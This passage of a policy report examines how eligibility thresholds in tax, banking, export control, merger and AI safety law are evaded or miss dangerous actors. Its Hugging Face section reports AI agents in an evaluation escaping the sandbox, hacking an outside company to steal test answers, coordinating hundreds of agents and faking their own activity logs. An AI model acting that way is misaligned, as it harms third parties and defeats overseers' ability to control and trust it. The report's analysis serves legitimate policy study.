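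*The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji 2009) compared the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after the tax and found a new cluster just below the threshold. A 2006 preprint of the paper gives the details. The data covered about 14,800 corporations a year, all of them listed companies or their subsidiaries. Between 1988 and 1990 the density of corporations at the threshold rose by 12.4 percent, and changes in the firms' age, industry and workforce explained almost none of the rise. Corporations became scarcer between about 560 million and 1.08 billion yen, roughly the range where splitting a company in two puts both halves under the threshold. The same comparison for 1998 and 2000, after the threshold had moved, showed no such shift.

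Onji also estimates that the tax influenced the founding of 10.7 to 12.7 percent of the new corporations in these groups between July 1988 and March 1991. This estimate is less certain than the clustering, because Japan's economy was booming and companies were founding subsidiaries for other reasons too. Groups of companies can also split more easily than independent firms.

For example, in November 1988, as the tax bill was going through parliament, the trucking group S-Line founded a company with the same telephone number, address and chief representative as one of its existing delivery companies. The two companies had combined sales of 529 million yen. Onji estimates that S-Line saved about 14 million yen ($93,000) over three years through this company and another it founded in 1990. The government made the scheme less generous in October 1991, and in 1994 S-Line merged the 1990 company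 into the delivery company.

Japanese law already had a rule against splitting. The tax office treated a new company and its parent as one if related parties held most of the new company's shares and the parent had founded it by contributing assets other than cash. A parent could avoid the rule by founding the company with cash. Even when the rule applied, the tax office taxed the two separately in later years if they belonged to different industries. A better rule would depend on who controls the companies, whatever their legal history.

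Splitting cost the Japanese treasury about 22 billion yen in 1990, only 3.4 percent of the revenue it gave up through the special treatment of small businesses. Most of the rest went to companies that were small anyway. The loss of efficiency was probably modest too, because groups often split off their transport divisions, which can run fairly independently. A weak rule against splitting would do more harm in a safety law, because a developer that split successfully could escape a whole set of duties.

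### Banks that jump over $10 billion

American banking law applies the $10 billion threshold to a group of companies as a whole, so a bank holding company cannot get under it by dividing its assets among several small banks. Banks near the threshold have therefore either slowed their growth or grown well past it in one step.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set the threshold at $10 billion in assets. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examines banks above it, and a cap roughly halves the fee they earn on each debit card payment. Banks that stay above it for four quarters must also run yearly stress tests, which estimate how they would fare in a recession.

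*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, looks at banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets. In the five years or so before the Dodd-Frank Act, 48 percent of these banks' quarterly asset figures were under $10 billion, and afterwards 77 percent were. The chance that a bank just below $10 billion would cross the line and stay above it for a year fell from 15 percent to 7 percent. There was no similar shift in the size ranges on either side.

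Most of these banks only delayed crossing the $10 billion threshold. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) found that banks slowed their growth as they approached it, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and then sped up as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. The waiting banks earned a lower return on their assets, and the banks they eventually bought were larger and riskier.

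Nicoletti told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that buying another bank helps because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, and a bigger bank can spread it over more assets. If the new duties cost $15 million a year (an invented figure) and a bank earns 1 percent of its assets, the duties take 15 percent of its profit at $10.1 billion in assets, but 11 percent if it buys a competitor and reaches $14 billion. Buying a competitor doesn't reduce the share of profit lost to the cap on debit card fees in this way, because that loss grows with the number of customers. An earlier brief by the same three researchers, Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew (2018), in *Bright Lines*, found that banks near the line also paid more for the banks they bought than similar banks had before the act.

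This evidence is good but not conclusive. When Ballew and colleagues controlled for permanent differences between individual banks, the estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. Marsh and Jacobs, in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, looked at a longer period and found a similar split. Between mid-2010 and the end of 2024, 61 banks crossed $10 billion. Of these, 57 grew at a median rate of 9.9 percent a year, or 4.6 percent without mergers. The other four grew faster and passed $50 billion. Banks that stayed below $10 billion grew by 4.9 percent a year, almost all of it without mergers. But buying other banks makes any bank more likely to cross a threshold, so these growth rates cannot show how many of the mergers the threshold caused.

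Liberty Street Economics points out that discouraging banks from growing can be useful if the failure of a very large bank endangers the whole system, though nobody considers a $10 billion bank that dangerous. Banks that jump the threshold through acquisitions undermine this defence, because they become larger and the banks they acquire are riskier. Nicoletti advises regulators to consider mergers before they set several requirements at the same asset size.

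An AI start-up approaching $500 million in revenue could make the same calculation and sell itself to a large developer. This would be bad for competition but not obviously bad for safety, since all the buyer's duties would then apply to the start-up's models.

A bank can also keep the business but change which firm does it. ICLE, a law and economics think tank critical of the debit card cap, argues that the cap encouraged financial technology companies and banks to form partnerships designed largely to avoid the $10 billion threshold. A payment app can place its customers' accounts with a small partner bank, whose cards still earn the higher fee. Whether the cap applies depends only on the bank's size, even if the app has millions of customers.

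### Nvidia's chips for China

The closest case in AI comes from export controls. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China, citing China's use of AI to modernise its military. The rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The second, listed in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

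The American chip designer Nvidia had two leading products above both limits, the A100 and the H100. It made versions of them for China, the A800 and H800, with the same processing score and a slower connection. These are the figures in Nvidia's specifications:

| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
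| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that this was legal. It was also easy, because the rule covered only chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia just had to lower the one that mattered less to its customers. The slower connection did make the chips worse. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow link delays training. But engineers can work around part of the delay, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

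A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The new version dropped the transfer rate. A data centre chip now needed a licence if its processing score was at least 4,800, or if its score was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92.

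Performance density is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The agency added it to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Splitting a chip lowers a total such as its score but leaves a ratio such as density unchanged. The A100, for example, has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design into three equal chips, each would have had a score of 1,664, far below 4,800, but a density of about 6.0, so the rule would have covered all three.

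Two other provisions deal with splitting. Sellers have to calculate the score for a whole circuit board, so they cannot avoid the rule by mounting several weak chips together. The 2023 rule also requires a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters, or whose parent company's headquarters, are in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This stops Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries, a practice the agency had learned about from press reports. According to CSET, this was the first time the agency had used a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from cloud providers.

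To catch misreporting, the agency required chip factories to investigate if a customer's design has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory. Factories cannot calculate the score from a design file, so they otherwise depend on what the customer tells them. When only the regulated firm can calculate a precise measure, a crude warning sign that someone else can check is a useful backstop.

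Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, still fell below the redrafted rule's thresholds. For less powerful data centre chips, the 2023 rule had a lighter tier, in which the seller only has to notify the government before shipping to China. This tier started at a score of 2,400, or 1,600 if the density was at least 3.2. The H20 had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

### Getting under a compute line

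An AI developer could redesign its training to stay under a threshold, as Nvidia redesigned its chips. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to reduce the compute that a law would count while keeping the model's ability. It covers President Biden's 2023 order and the EU's AI Act, and the newer state laws have already closed some of the gaps.

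The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to build on an existing model in stages, none of which passes the threshold alone. The Biden order left it unclear whether to add the stages together. This method can be stopped by counting compute cumulatively, as California's law already requires. The AI Act also refers to the "cumulative" amount of compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose ignoring fine-tuning until it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because smaller amounts do not measurably improve a model's general performance. The exemption would be sensible for a single round of fine-tuning, but a developer could use it repeatedly. Three rounds of 14 percent, each measured against the model before it, would take a model from 7 × 10^25 operations to 1.04 × 10^26, past the American threshold of 10^26, without any round being counted. The 15 percent limit should therefore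 apply to the total fine-tuning compute since the original training run.

Counting all the compute used to build a model makes less sense when the original model belongs to someone else. Many companies adapt models that anyone can download, and few of them resemble frontier developers. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, instead set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of over $10 million.

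For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the two compute lines are almost the same. For one trained with 10^27, the European rule would let another company add 3 × 10^26 operations without taking on a provider's duties. That is three times the American threshold for a whole model. A drafter could prevent this by setting the line at a third of the original compute or a fixed number of operations, whichever is lower.

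Developers can also train a model on another model's outputs. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick, describes how this might work in the EU. A company trains a large "teacher" model with more than 10^25 operations. It then uses the teacher to train a smaller "student" with fewer than 10^25 operations that is nearly as capable, and offers only the student in the EU.

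The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but producing the teacher's answers takes far less compute than training the teacher did. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume a saving of up to ten times, so that a student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could count as 2 × 10^26. The real saving varies a lot, and a fixed multiplier would also cover many small, harmless students. Harned's answer seems more practical. The AI Act also allows regulators to classify a model by benchmarks and other technical tools, so they can consider the student's capabilities.

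Model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, creates a similar problem. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 operations this way would have a model equivalent to one trained from scratch with between 6 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^26. A regulator could not tell from that range which side of the threshold the model falls on.

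Of the ways to avoid a compute threshold, using more compute after training is the hardest to address by counting. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than usual can cut the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. They want regulators to take inference into account, but as the discussion of trigger measures showed, the amount varies by customer. It would be more workable to leave inference out of the compute total and test the model with as much inference as a determined user could afford.

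Testing the finished system would also help when it combines several models. Harned cites researchers who combined six freely available models, each trained with less than 10^26 operations, into a system that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o on a benchmark.

Affiliates could also split a training run. One company might train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and pass it to a sister company, which adds another 6 × 10^25. California's law adds up the revenue of affiliates, but it defines a frontier developer by the compute that a particular person or company has used or intends to use. A court might treat the two companies as one anyway, but it would be safer for the statute to explicitly count operations by any company under common control as the developer's own.

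Splitting a training run among data centres does not avoid a threshold on the model's total compute, but it can avoid rules that apply to each data centre or cloud provider. Dean Ball's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional, discusses proposals to make cloud companies identify any customer who rents enough compute to train a large model. A customer could avoid being identified by splitting the run into perhaps three or four parts. This is technically difficult because chips in distant places have to stay synchronised, but most of the industry has commercial reasons to solve that problem.

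When a firm splits its activity to stay under a threshold, the remedy is for someone to add up the parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud providers' billing records as usable for monitoring today, but each provider's records cover only its own customers. The paper also found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, so cumulative counting and affiliate rules are only as reliable as those figures.

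### Passing a capability test by testing badly

A developer can stay under a capability threshold without changing the model. It can test an early version, or test the model with the safety training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so that the test measures refusals instead of ability. It can withhold tools that a real attacker would have, such as a web browser or a way to run code. It can also run several tests and report only the most favorable result.

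Suppose the threshold is a 50 percent success rate and the model's true rate is 55 percent. On a test with 40 tasks, the model will score below 50 percent about one time in five. If the developer runs five such tests and reports only the lowest score, it has about a 70 percent chance of reporting a score below the threshold without falsifying any figure.

The usual remedy is outside testing, but it helps only if the tester controls the important parts of the test. The tester should choose the tasks and work with the final model, with its refusals removed and tools available. The developer should file its test plan in advance and disclose every run, so that nobody can pick a favourable result afterwards. The law should guarantee the tester access, so that the tester has no need to be lenient to keep it.

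Outside testing does not help when the company being tested sets the threshold. Under California's SB 53, each large developer sets its own capability thresholds, so it could define the dangerous level so that its next model is unlikely to reach it. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set minimum levels, or at least be able to reject a company's definitions.

### Whether AI developers have done any of this

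The examples of compute loopholes in Pistillo and Villalobos and in Harned are hypothetical, and Ball wrote that he was not very worried about OpenAI or another leading company hiding the scale of its training. The argument that a developer would train below a threshold to escape its duties therefore rests on incentives and comparisons with other industries, not on a documented case.

This is weak reassurance, because avoidance would be hard to detect. Developers seldom publish how much compute they used, and a model kept under a threshold for legal reasons looks the same as one kept small for other reasons. DeepSeek, for example, had good reasons to economise on compute regardless of any AI law, since export controls limited the chips it could buy.

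Incentives suggest where avoidance is most likely. Nvidia redesigned its chips because it would otherwise have lost most of its sales of advanced chips to China. An American AI developer that stayed just under 10^26 operations would avoid only some reporting, which costs very little compared with the training run, so it has almost no reason to do this. Avoidance is more likely in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower and the duties above it are heavier. A mid-sized company planning a run slightly above 10^25 operations would have the most to gain from staying below.

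## Dangerous firms and models below the line

Rules against avoidance target people such as the owner who splits a company to get below a threshold. They do nothing about the many dangerous firms and models that are below a threshold simply because they are small by the measure lawmakers chose.

### Two kinds of error

Every threshold covers some firms or models that are harmless and misses some that are dangerous. Lowering it covers more of the dangerous ones, but also more of the harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the sizes of the dangerous ones, which a drafter usually has to guess.

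Suppose there are 1,000 AI models, of which 13 are dangerous. The dangerous ones are four of the five models above 10^26 FLOP, six of the 30 between 10^25 and 10^26, two of the 100 between 10^24 and 10^25, and one of the 865 below 10^24. Each model the rules cover costs $1 million in compliance and supervision, whether or not it is dangerous. All these numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Models covered | Harmless but covered | Dangerous but missed | Total cost if each miss costs $10 million | Total cost if each miss costs $100 million |
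|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 5 | 1 | 9 | $95 million | $905 million |
| 10^25 | 35 | 25 | 3 | $65 million | $335 million |
| 10^24 | 135 | 123 | 1 | $145 million | $235 million |
| None | 1,000 | 987 | 0 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

The best of these thresholds is 10^25 if missing a dangerous model costs $10 million, and 10^24 if it costs $100 million. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 covers 30 more models, six of them dangerous, at a cost of $5 million per dangerous model. The next step down costs $50 million per dangerous model, and catching the last one by abolishing the threshold costs $865 million. A drafter who fears billion-dollar disasters from very small models would therefore want no threshold, at least for duties that would prevent those disasters.

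When a dangerous firm or model falls below the threshold, only the harm that coverage would have prevented counts against the threshold. That may be much less than the harm that occurred.

The two errors also differ in who notices them. A harmless company that has to comply knows its compliance costs and can complain to its legislator, but nobody can point to a missed system until something goes wrong. Lobbying therefore tends to push thresholds up, as it did with the revenue line in California's SB 53. The Reason Foundation counts SB 53's clear and limited scope among its strengths, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that more developers could come into scope as computing improves and investment grows. Orrick's concern is that the law will cover harmless companies, but the evidence from its first year is mostly about systems it misses.

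### Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, asked Congress to raise that threshold, arguing that a bank like his posed no systemic risk. In 2018 Congress made the stricter standards automatic only at $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve choose which of them to apply between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve chose a fairly light set.

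Silicon Valley Bank's parent passed $50 billion in assets in 2017, so the old threshold would have applied to it. Its assets then grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021, still below the new threshold. The bank had put much of the money into long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and many belonged to technology start-ups whose investors talked to one another. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March.

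Two days later the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits under a legal exception for threats to the wider financial system. A bank that Congress had not considered important enough for automatic strict supervision thus turned out to be systemically important. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation first estimated the cost to its fund at about $20 billion.

In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published its review, led by Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first, then supervisors, who missed how vulnerable the bank was and acted too slowly on the problems they found. It also blamed the rule changes of 2018 and 2019. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. The review estimated that the bank would have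 fallen about 9 percent short in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. The bank would also have faced stress tests sooner. Under the new rules, its first was not due until 2024, three years after it passed $100 billion in assets.

Randal Quarles, who led the 2019 changes as Barr's predecessor, denied that they caused the failure, and there is a good case for that view. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test assumed a deep recession with interest rates near zero, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. The bank's largest losses, around $15 billion, were on bonds it had said it would hold to maturity, and neither the old capital rules nor the new ones counted them. A bank can also fix a 9 percent shortfall in liquid assets without changing its business. Even a bank that met the ratio would have struggled, because depositors withdrew or tried to withdraw about 85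 percent of deposits in two days, far more than the ratio assumes for a month.

Supervisors already knew of problems at the bank. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. This suggests that the missing rules mattered less than what supervisors did with the information they had. But the review also reports that the policy shift behind the higher threshold made supervisors less assertive, because staff felt they had to gather more evidence before acting. If so, raising the threshold weakened supervision in addition to exempting the bank from rules.

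The old rules would probably not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, though they might have forced it to confront its problems earlier. They could still have been justified, since even a one in ten chance of preventing the failure would have saved an expected $2 billion. The bank was dangerous because of its uninsured deposits, concentrated customer base and long-term bonds, and total assets measure none of these. A lower threshold would have covered the bank, but also dozens of less risky ones.

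### Mergers that nobody had to report

American merger law offers a cleaner test, because Congress raised a threshold without changing what the law forbids. Since the late 1970s, firms planning a large enough merger have had to notify the antitrust agencies and wait before completing it. Congress raised the main size threshold from $15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001. The agencies could still challenge a smaller merger that harmed competition, but they now had to find out about it themselves.

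Notifications fell from 4,926 in the 2000 fiscal year to 1,187 in 2002, partly because the stock market boom ended. To separate that effect from the effect of the exemption, Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared newly exempted deals with larger deals that firms still had to report. Wollmann also separated mergers between competitors, meaning firms in the same narrow industry, from other mergers. Firms have little reason to fear an antitrust challenge to a merger between a bakery and a software company, so an exemption should not change how many such mergers take place.

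In an invented example, there are 200 mergers a year between competitors in the newly exempt range before the change and 250 afterwards. Over the same period, mergers between non-competitors fall by 10 percent, as do large mergers of both kinds. Without the exemption, mergers between competitors in that range should also have fallen by 10 percent, to 180. The exemption therefore accounts for 70 extra mergers a year, more than the observed increase of 50.

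Wollmann found that investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that range rose sharply. There was no similar rise in mergers between non-competitors or in larger deals. The notification requirement had apparently been deterring mergers between competitors as well as revealing them.

Not every merger between competitors is harmful, and industry codes show only roughly which firms compete. A small deal does little damage by itself, but a company can make many of them in the same industry. In a later paper on American dialysis clinics, Wollmann found that the reporting exemption let through local mergers of a kind the Federal Trade Commission routinely blocked when firms had to report them, and that patients' care got worse.

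The price of a deal can also be a poor measure of the harm it does. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, studied drug companies that bought start-ups developing competing drugs. They estimated that the buyer aimed to stop the start-up's project in 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample, and such purchases were unusually common just below the notification threshold. A drug that has not reached the market can be cheap to buy even if it would have brought a lot of competition.

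The main lesson for drafters is to choose carefully which duties to remove below a threshold. Notification cost firms far less than a forced sale or a lawsuit would have, but once small mergers were exempt from it, the more expensive parts of the law were nearly useless against them. A law on AI can exempt small developers from audits and still require them to report the few facts a regulator would need to notice a problem.

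### Frontier models under 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some of these were at the frontier. This suggests that a dangerous model below a compute threshold could come from the ordinary work of one of the world's best-resourced developers, as well as from the clever outsider people usually worry about.

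In 2025 Anthropic had already told the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. At the price of roughly $140 million per 10^26 operations used earlier in this report, $30 million would buy about 2 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold and far below the American one. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Some may have been, since McCandlish's statement covered only most of the year's models.

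Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations. But it owes a transparency report only for a new frontier model, and its published safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. If Anthropic has trained one such model, the law covers the company but not most of the models it released in 2026. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so the law would matter more for a developer that would rather not publish them.

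McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, so the disclosure is of limited use to drafters. If the models took 9 × 10^25 operations, a slightly lower line would catch them, but if they took 2 × 10^25, the line would have to fall by a factor of five or more. It is also unclear whether the totals include reinforcement learning and the other later stages that California counts. A developer could easily be below the line by its own count but above it by the statute's method.

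Anthropic favours a lower threshold, so the disclosure helps its case. But a lower threshold would also bring more of its own models under the law, so the disclosure is partly against its interest. The added burden on Anthropic would be small, since it says it already follows the practices SB 53 requires, and the change would also reach competitors that may not. None of this is a reason to doubt the claim, which fits CSIS's inference from public estimates that the American threshold covers only xAI and OpenAI in practice. That inference looked too narrow when outside estimates were the only evidence, but it looks more plausible now.

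Instead of lowering the line, a law could keep 10^26 as the test for which companies it covers, and apply its duties to all of a covered company's most capable models, however the company trained them. This would cover Anthropic's smaller frontier models without bringing in any new company. It would not cover a developer that has never trained a model above the line, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives DeepSeek as an example. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in tests that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A model's risk depends partly on how well its developer has protected it, which training compute doesn't measure.

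### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally. The models worked as agents, taking many steps towards a goal without supervision. They used a software flaw to get from the test environment to the open internet, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents were in effect trying to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had found, and some 700 joined the attack. METR, which OpenAI let in to investigate, found that agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

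OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, but no Californian rule required it to. SB 53, in force since January, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, however, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He could have meant the law's compute threshold or its definition of an incident, and each would call for a different change to the law.

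Some remarks suggest a problem with coverage. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI later asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, which seems to imply that the law did not cover them.

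That is unlikely to be the main explanation, given the statute's definitions. Under the text that the California Department of Technology reproduces, OpenAI almost certainly counts as a frontier developer, because Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 operations. A developer qualifies once it starts training such a model, whether or not the model is on sale.

The definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the four kinds as tampering with a model that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materialises, a loss of control that results in injury or major property damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. The fourth sounds like what happened at OpenAI, but the summary leaves out two of the statute's conditions. The model must deceive its developer outside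 an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The attack began in an evaluation designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue that the first condition was met, particularly given the faked logs. The second is harder to argue, because stealing test answers from a hosting company is far less serious than the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. Whether the episode still showed that a catastrophe had become more likely is a matter of judgment, which the developer makes first.

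The state's explanation supports this. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that AI companies do not have to report every cybersecurity incident under SB 53. The attack therefore most probably fell outside the law because of the kind of incident it was, rather than because of the compute threshold. But the law's definition of an incident also requires the model involved to be a frontier model, and the attack could have failed both requirements. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train the models in the test.

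The comparison with SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, supports this reading. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the attack. It had the same compute threshold of 10^26, but its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm. Wiener has an obvious interest in the claim, and one could dispute whether the attack met that condition, but the definition was clearly wider.

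According to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the attack was reportable in Europe and OpenAI disclosed it to the European AI Office. Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable. Europe has both a lower compute line and a different definition, so the comparison alone cannot show which of these explains why the attack was reportable there.

OpenAI's proposed change to the definition would cover conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This fits the Hugging Face attack closely, perhaps too closely, because it would still exclude an agent that switched off its developer's monitoring but harmed no outside company. The state's November 2026 recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026),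 go further, calling for wider incident reporting and for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow.

Widening the definition would not be enough. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either. If some of Anthropic's frontier models are below 10^26, as McCandlish says, the compute threshold could exclude an incident involving one of them from the law even if the definition were perfect.

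There is little reason, though, to set a high threshold for incident reports. The formula for the best threshold divides the fixed cost of a duty by the harm it prevents. A developer that has no incidents files no reports, so the fixed cost is close to zero, and so is the best threshold. The merger evidence suggests that a cheap notice can achieve much of what a law does. The state would still bear the cost of reading trivial reports, but a sensible definition of an incident limits that cost better than a count of operations does. The reports would also need evidence behind them. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not tell developers which records to keep after an incident, so a state that later doubted a developer's judgment might find little to examine.

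### Small models for biology and chemistry

Some models are far below any compute line because their subject is narrow. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from DNA sequences instead of text. It has 40 billion parameters and its training data ran to about 9 trillion letters of DNA. A common approximation for training compute is six operations per parameter for each unit of data:

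6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute was about 2 percent of the American threshold and a fifth of the European one. It was also about twenty times the threshold of 10^23 operations that President Biden's revoked order set for biological models. The order would therefore have covered Evo 2, but none of the current laws does.

Arc's researchers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of Evo 2's training data, so that the model would be bad at designing them. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans. The model got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and showed some ability to pick out mutations that help the Covid virus escape immunity. These gains were modest and far short of what it would take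 to make a working pathogen. But no law required the developer to adopt the safeguard, and outsiders could partly undo it with little computation.

In chemistry the compute can be smaller still. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at a small American drug company whose software normally proposed new molecules and penalized toxicity. For a conference on chemical weapons, the researchers had it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and others that the software predicted to be deadlier. The researchers made none of them, and making a nerve agent is much harder than designing one. Still, the company would have fallen far below every size threshold in this report, whether for compute, revenue, spending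 or headcount.

Lowering the compute line would not bring such models under the current laws, because SB 53 applies only to foundation models and the European duties only to general-purpose ones. A model that produces only DNA sequences is normally too narrow to count as either. Covering such models requires a separate rule that names their subject matter, as the Biden order did.

Such a rule would repeat the first error in a severe form. Most biology models are harmless and useful, and many of their developers are university laboratories with no compliance staff. Above 10^23 FLOP, the Biden order required only reporting, which a laboratory could manage, but requiring an audit or a safety framework like California's would be out of proportion for nearly all of them. It may be less burdensome to intervene at a later step. Anyone who wants to turn a designed sequence into a real virus normally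 has to obtain the DNA, and many of the companies that make DNA to order already voluntarily screen orders for dangerous sequences. A law requiring all such companies to screen every order would work whether the design came from a model trained with 10^22 FLOP, one trained with 10^27, or a textbook.

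## Designation by a regulator's judgment

Lowering a compute threshold far enough to catch every dangerous model would also catch hundreds of harmless ones. A lawmaker can instead let a regulator pick out the few dangerous models and put them under stricter rules. This is called designation, and it can apply to a firm or a model. Financial regulators have used it for more than a decade, and European competition officials since 2023. How well it works depends mostly on how much of the decision comes from a formula and on who has the burden of proof when a firm objects.

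### How supervisors score the largest banks

The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the main financial centres, wants the most important international banks to hold extra capital. Total assets are a poor guide to importance, because a bank that safeguards investors' securities can have a modest balance sheet even though its failure could stop much of the market from settling trades. The Committee therefore published a scoring method in 2011 and updated it in 2013. The method used 12 indicators, and a later revision added a thirteenth, trading volume. The indicators belong to five categories, each worth a fifth of the score.

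For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. It expresses the result in basis points (hundredths of a percent), so a bank that did all the business in the sample would score 10,000.

| Category | The bank's share of the sample total | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 2.5% | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to financial firms 2.0%, borrowing from them 2.6%, securities issued 2.0% | 220 |
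| Substitutability | Payments 1.8%, assets in custody 1.2%, underwriting 3.4%, trading volume 2.6% | 200 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives 4.5%, trading securities 2.5%, hard-to-value assets 2.0% | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims 2.0%, foreign liabilities 2.2% | 210 |

Each category score is the average of its indicators, except that underwriting and trading volume carry half weight. The average of the five categories is 236.

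A bank with 130 points or more is a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB. The American rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, has the same cutoff. The extra capital a G-SIB must hold starts at 1 percent of risk-weighted assets (the bank's assets, with risky ones counting for more) and rises every 100 points, to 1.5 percent at 230, 2 percent at 330, 2.5 percent at 430 and 3.5 percent at 530. If the invented bank has €600 billion of risk-weighted assets, it must hold €9 billion of extra capital at its score of 236. At 229 it would need €6 billion.

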